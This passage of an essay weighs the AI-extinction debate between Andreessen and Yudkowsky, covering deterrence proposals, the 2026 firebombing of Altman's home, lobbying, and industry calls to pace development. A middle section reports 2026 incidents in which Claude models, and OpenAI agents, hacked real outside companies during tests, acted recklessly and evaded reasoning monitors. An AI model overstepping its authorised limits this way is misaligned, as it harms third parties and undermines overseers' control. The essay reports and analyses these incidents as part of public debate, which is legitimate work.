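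By 2025 other people were writing about attacks on data centres in the language of military strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers hold back from dangerous AI projects because each expects the others to sabotage them. They denied advocating attacks and compared their work to Cold War writing about mutual assured destruction. Their scheme requires no treaty, and states threaten each other's projects simply because they fear those projects.

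*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out a weakness in this scheme, which treats physical attack as the last resort after covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If the big AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". Yudkowsky's plan raises a similar worry, although he wants the great powers to agree on the rules first.

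His own institute has argued against relying on such threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures, including one in which countries slow each other's AI work through sabotage and deterrence. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one where countries build an "off switch" for AI and agree to halt.

Yudkowsky argued for a ban again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. The institute has also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. Yudkowsky summarises the idea as moving the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and using them only under international supervision. That is milder than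 his demand in TIME to shut down every large cluster.

In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the ban on large training runs. He acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. If the final penalty is an airstrike, governments could bomb a site because they had misjudged what was happening inside it.

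### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The argument about violence returned in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) called the 20-year-old suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. He had posted in the online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation.

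The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some tech industry supporters in the White House and Silicon Valley blamed AI's critics for creating a climate of fear. According to NonZero Newsletter, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) paraphrased Andreessen as saying that people who preach an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. In June 2023 he had written only that some cults are very dangerous and can end in violence and death.

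Shapira said in his debate that he distinctly remembered Andreessen and others posting in 2023 that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. He gave no exact date and was speaking from memory three years later, so his recollection would need to be confirmed before it could count as evidence that Andreessen reacted that spring. Andreessen and Yudkowsky are not known to have argued the point with each other publicly.

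Much of the criticism in 2026 was about the effects of predicting extinction. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". Solana had given the same warning earlier, and it looks stronger after the attack than it did in 2023. But the claim is about how some listeners behave, and a prediction could have this effect whether or not it is accurate.

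Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that private attacks could not prevent the disaster. He says other researchers would replace anyone who was stopped, other companies would buy the chips, and data centres abroad would keep running. Stopping five per cent of AI research, in his view, would only delay everyone's death slightly. The X user XLR8Harder complained that thinking violence is ineffective "is different to not wanting violence". That is a fair criticism of anyone who condemns violence only for its results, but Yudkowsky also objects to unlawful violence because people cannot predict or avoid it.

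Yudkowsky also complained that opponents keep attributing to him the phrase "bombing datacenters", which he never used. He says that when he corrects them, they reply that he "pretty much said that". The phrase leaves out the governments, the ban and the failed diplomacy, so a lone attacker could take it as encouragement much more easily than the original. Yudkowsky had warned of something similar on 30 March 2023, when he wrote that describing his treaty as violence "may even encourage actual terrorism".

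## Are the warnings testable, and who gains from them?

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that people who warn that AI could destroy humanity had offered no testable hypothesis, and that AI could not want to kill anyone because it was not alive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed him a few months earlier, replied that month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. Patel agreed with much of the essay, including that people exaggerate the danger of misinformation and that regulation often backfires. But he complained that Andreessen offered aphorisms instead of arguments about the risk of losing control of AI.

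That is a little harsh, because Andreessen did give a reason: evolution made animals fight to survive, and AI has no such history. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a thing can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program will sacrifice its queen to reach checkmate, though it has no desires. Andreessen could reply that people gave the program that goal. The question is then whether developers can reliably get an AI to pursue the goal they intended within the limits they intended, which they can study in a laboratory.

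Andreessen's demand for a test was reasonable, but nobody can run an experiment that would settle the whole claim, because if the claim is true, no one would survive to see the result. Researchers can only check parts of the forecast, such as whether AI systems do harmful things their developers did not intend, whether developers notice beforehand, whether the systems hide what they are doing, and whether they could defeat people who tried to stop them. Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory might cross the critical threshold without noticing, so years without a disaster would hardly reassure him. His position is consistent, since a warning sign could be strong evidence of danger even if its absence is only weak evidence of safety. But it makes his forecast hard to disprove before the predicted disaster, which was Andreessen's complaint.

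### The cult comparison

Calling the believers a cult does not show that their warnings are false. If a religious community gives up tobacco because of a revelation, its members will still get less lung cancer. How people came to a belief and how they behave once they hold it do not determine whether it is true.

The comparison does give a reason to start out sceptical, because many close-knit groups have predicted the end of the world and so far all of them have been wrong. But evidence about how AI systems behave should be able to change that initial judgment. The judgment also depends on whether the warners belong with those groups or with, for example, the scientists who warned about nuclear war. And the definition of millenarianism that Andreessen copied fits Yudkowsky badly in one respect, because millenarians usually expect the faithful to be saved, while Yudkowsky expected everyone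 to die, including himself.

A week before the June essay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

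These people are hard to describe as a fringe. Andreessen had allowed for this by saying that the cult had drawn in some real industry experts. But if every eminent person who agrees counts as another recruit, nothing could falsify the cult theory either. The signatures do not prove much about the danger itself, because the sentence gives no probability or date and endorses no policy, and many signers would have rejected Yudkowsky's ban. Some signers also ran the companies that Andreessen suspected of being bootleggers, so the statement gave him material for that charge even though it weakened his claim about a cult.

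### What the incidents of 2026 add

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In July the company had called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models' output repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the beliefs expressed in that output.

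The company's researchers now saw two faults, which were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. They re-ran the most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model conceded that real harm was more likely but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. A third model had stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it kept going in most re-runs.

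These results count against Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. The models were not alive and nobody had meant them to attack outsiders, but they did so because it looked like a way to complete the exercise. The results also support Yudkowsky's claim that developers do not yet know how to give an AI the concerns they want it to have. Anthropic had audited its models before release without discovering how serious the problem was, and it found one of the incidents, from January, only in August. When the researchers tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

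The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The testers had instructed the models to hack something and removed safeguards that the company puts on its public products. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. Yudkowsky's forecast requires an AI far more capable than people and able to win against them, and the incidents don't show that such a system is coming or that it would win.

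There was also some progress of the kind Andreessen expects from engineers who build, test and repair. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the researchers never found a single root cause. They were also cautious about the lower figure, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was a simulation.

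The incidents probably don't count as devious behaviour, which Andreessen had told Thompson would change his mind, because the models were doing a job that people had given them. But this means he is looking for the wrong thing, since the machine in the paperclip story is also only doing its job and never acquires a goal of its own.

### Who would profit from a slowdown

In July 2023 Andreessen also applied the bootlegger argument to large AI companies, as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. He thought they were using other people's genuine concerns to get an outsized say in the rules. Unlike the cult theory, outsiders can test this one by checking whether large laboratories ask for rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves.

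The 2026 calls for a slowdown are a fair test of this. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. A few days later Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They wanted the world to be able to slow down if it had to, but did not ask it to slow down yet. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

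A cartel would gain little from that request, which included no licences and no burden on startups. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so the signatories had money at stake, but it is not obvious whether a slowdown would cut the value of their shares or raise it by holding back competitors.

The chief executives' proposals fit the theory better. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and told CBS News that the speed of progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). Altman agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him promising to copy Amodei's commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access". In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and wrote that the word "frontier" "sounds like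 statesmanship and functions like a moat". *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) also looks for a commercial explanation, and suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

Trent's worry about the referee has some basis. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate its incidents, but the agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides must consent to an extension. An evaluator who needs the company's permission is in a weaker position than a government inspector.

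Evaluators also cost money, which a rich company can spare more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. The slowdown itself is harder to explain as a way to keep out competitors. In Trent's summary, Amodei wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly, without pausing training. That would first restrict the companies with the strongest models, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Much would depend on details such as how small a developer must be to escape the rules and who appoints the evaluators.

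Anthropic's stance on copying is a clearer case of safety and profit favoring the same policy. That summer it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, and warned that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed an open letter praising the tradition of building on existing technologies, though the company denied ever advocating a ban on models whose weights anyone can download. Less distillation might well make such attacks harder, and it would certainly protect Anthropic from cheap competitors.

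The big companies don't all want the same thing either. Three days after Amodei's September essay, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips for training AI, argued against slowing down and said "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report that Slashdot quoted in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). His position would also make his company money. Some people who warn about AI have given up jobs over their views. Trent mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People rarely quit a leading laboratory to help it advertise, which is a reason to doubt Trent's view that this was part of the marketing.

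### OpenAI stops training

A bootlegger would be unlikely to stop its own training, because it would lose time to its rivals. OpenAI did stop, in 2026. That July, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that this had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

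The halt had little in common with the 2023 request except that a leading laboratory interrupted its own training because of a safety problem. OpenAI stopped alone after something had gone wrong, while the Future of Life Institute had asked every key actor to stop together as a precaution against systems nobody had built yet.

Both sides of the 2023 argument can cite OpenAI's halt. Ng and others had doubted that a pause was practical, and OpenAI showed that a laboratory can at least interrupt its own training. The halt does not test Cowen's fear that a temporary pause would become permanent, because he was mainly afraid of what legislators would do, and none were involved. Mowshowitz had wanted the laboratories to practise stopping together, but OpenAI stopped alone. The halt is only modest evidence of good faith, since any manufacturer might shut down a production line after an accident.

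### Andreessen's own stake

Andreessen had questioned other people's motives, which invited questions about his own. His firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to The Information, as cited in a TIME profile of him. He has also sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest AI developers. So he had interests on both sides when he warned that big companies were scheming against small ones, but he would not have profited from a six-month halt or a worldwide ban either as an investor or as a board member.

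His firm also became active in politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. That month they also explained why they were backing Donald Trump for president. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, says the firm spent $6.24 million on lobbying from 2023 to 2025, on AI, digital assets and other matters. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the two founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state rules on AI, according to filings released in April 2026. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, puts total spending by the firm and its founders on the 2026 midterm elections at $115 million across all causes.

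John O'Farrell, a former partner at the firm, objected to this in an opinion piece, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. An affiliate of Leading the Future had run an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who favoured regulating AI. O'Farrell thought every other legislator would understand it as a threat: "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He also criticised the other side, where Public First Action, a fund whose backers include Anthropic executives, had spent more than $3 million to help Bores.

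By Andreessen's own reasoning, people should discount his claims about regulation for the same reason they should discount Amodei's. A motive is a good reason to check someone's claims, especially when nobody else can see the evidence, as with a company's report on its own models. It may also explain why one argument gets more publicity than another. But it cannot show whether an AI would escape human control. Motives don't even predict opinions very well. Point Nine, another investor in AI startups, stood to profit from the same boom. In its reply to the June essay, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, it agreed completely with Andreessen about the benefits of AI but disagreed with him on other points.

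### Whether he has changed his mind

Andreessen's statements in 2025 and 2026 show no change in his position on regulation. In November 2025 he mocked Pope Leo XIV for suggesting that moral considerations should guide AI development, then deleted the post after a backlash (Gizmodo, *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash*). In June 2026 he published a long satirical post on AI regulation, which Coinlive summarised. In one half, he presented regulation as the death of the garage startup and joked that earlier regulators of this kind would have banned horse-drawn carriages. In the other, he ironically praised the order, safety and enormous compliance industry that regulation would bring. He drew no single conclusion, but the irony leaves little doubt that he opposes such regulation.

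He was more direct later that month. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation named after the slang for an estimated probability of catastrophe, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, and blamed regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Technology and the Future of Humanity*, a podcast from his own firm, he again presented technological progress as one of humanity's most powerful ways to solve problems.

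Andreessen's tone on the speed of change is calmer than in the June essay. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change too quickly, because a world of eight billion people is messy. If he is right that society absorbs AI slowly, there will be more time to notice problems. But Yudkowsky fears something that could happen inside a laboratory, however slowly society absorbs AI.

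All these statements came before the disclosures and appeals of July 2026, so they do not show what Andreessen thought of those events. On the 2024 podcast about Trump, which Techdirt quotes at length in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), his partner Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to banning cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said. Two years later, AI systems had broken into outside companies during tests at more than one laboratory. It is difficult to argue that nothing has started happening, although Horowitz had not said what would count as needing regulation.
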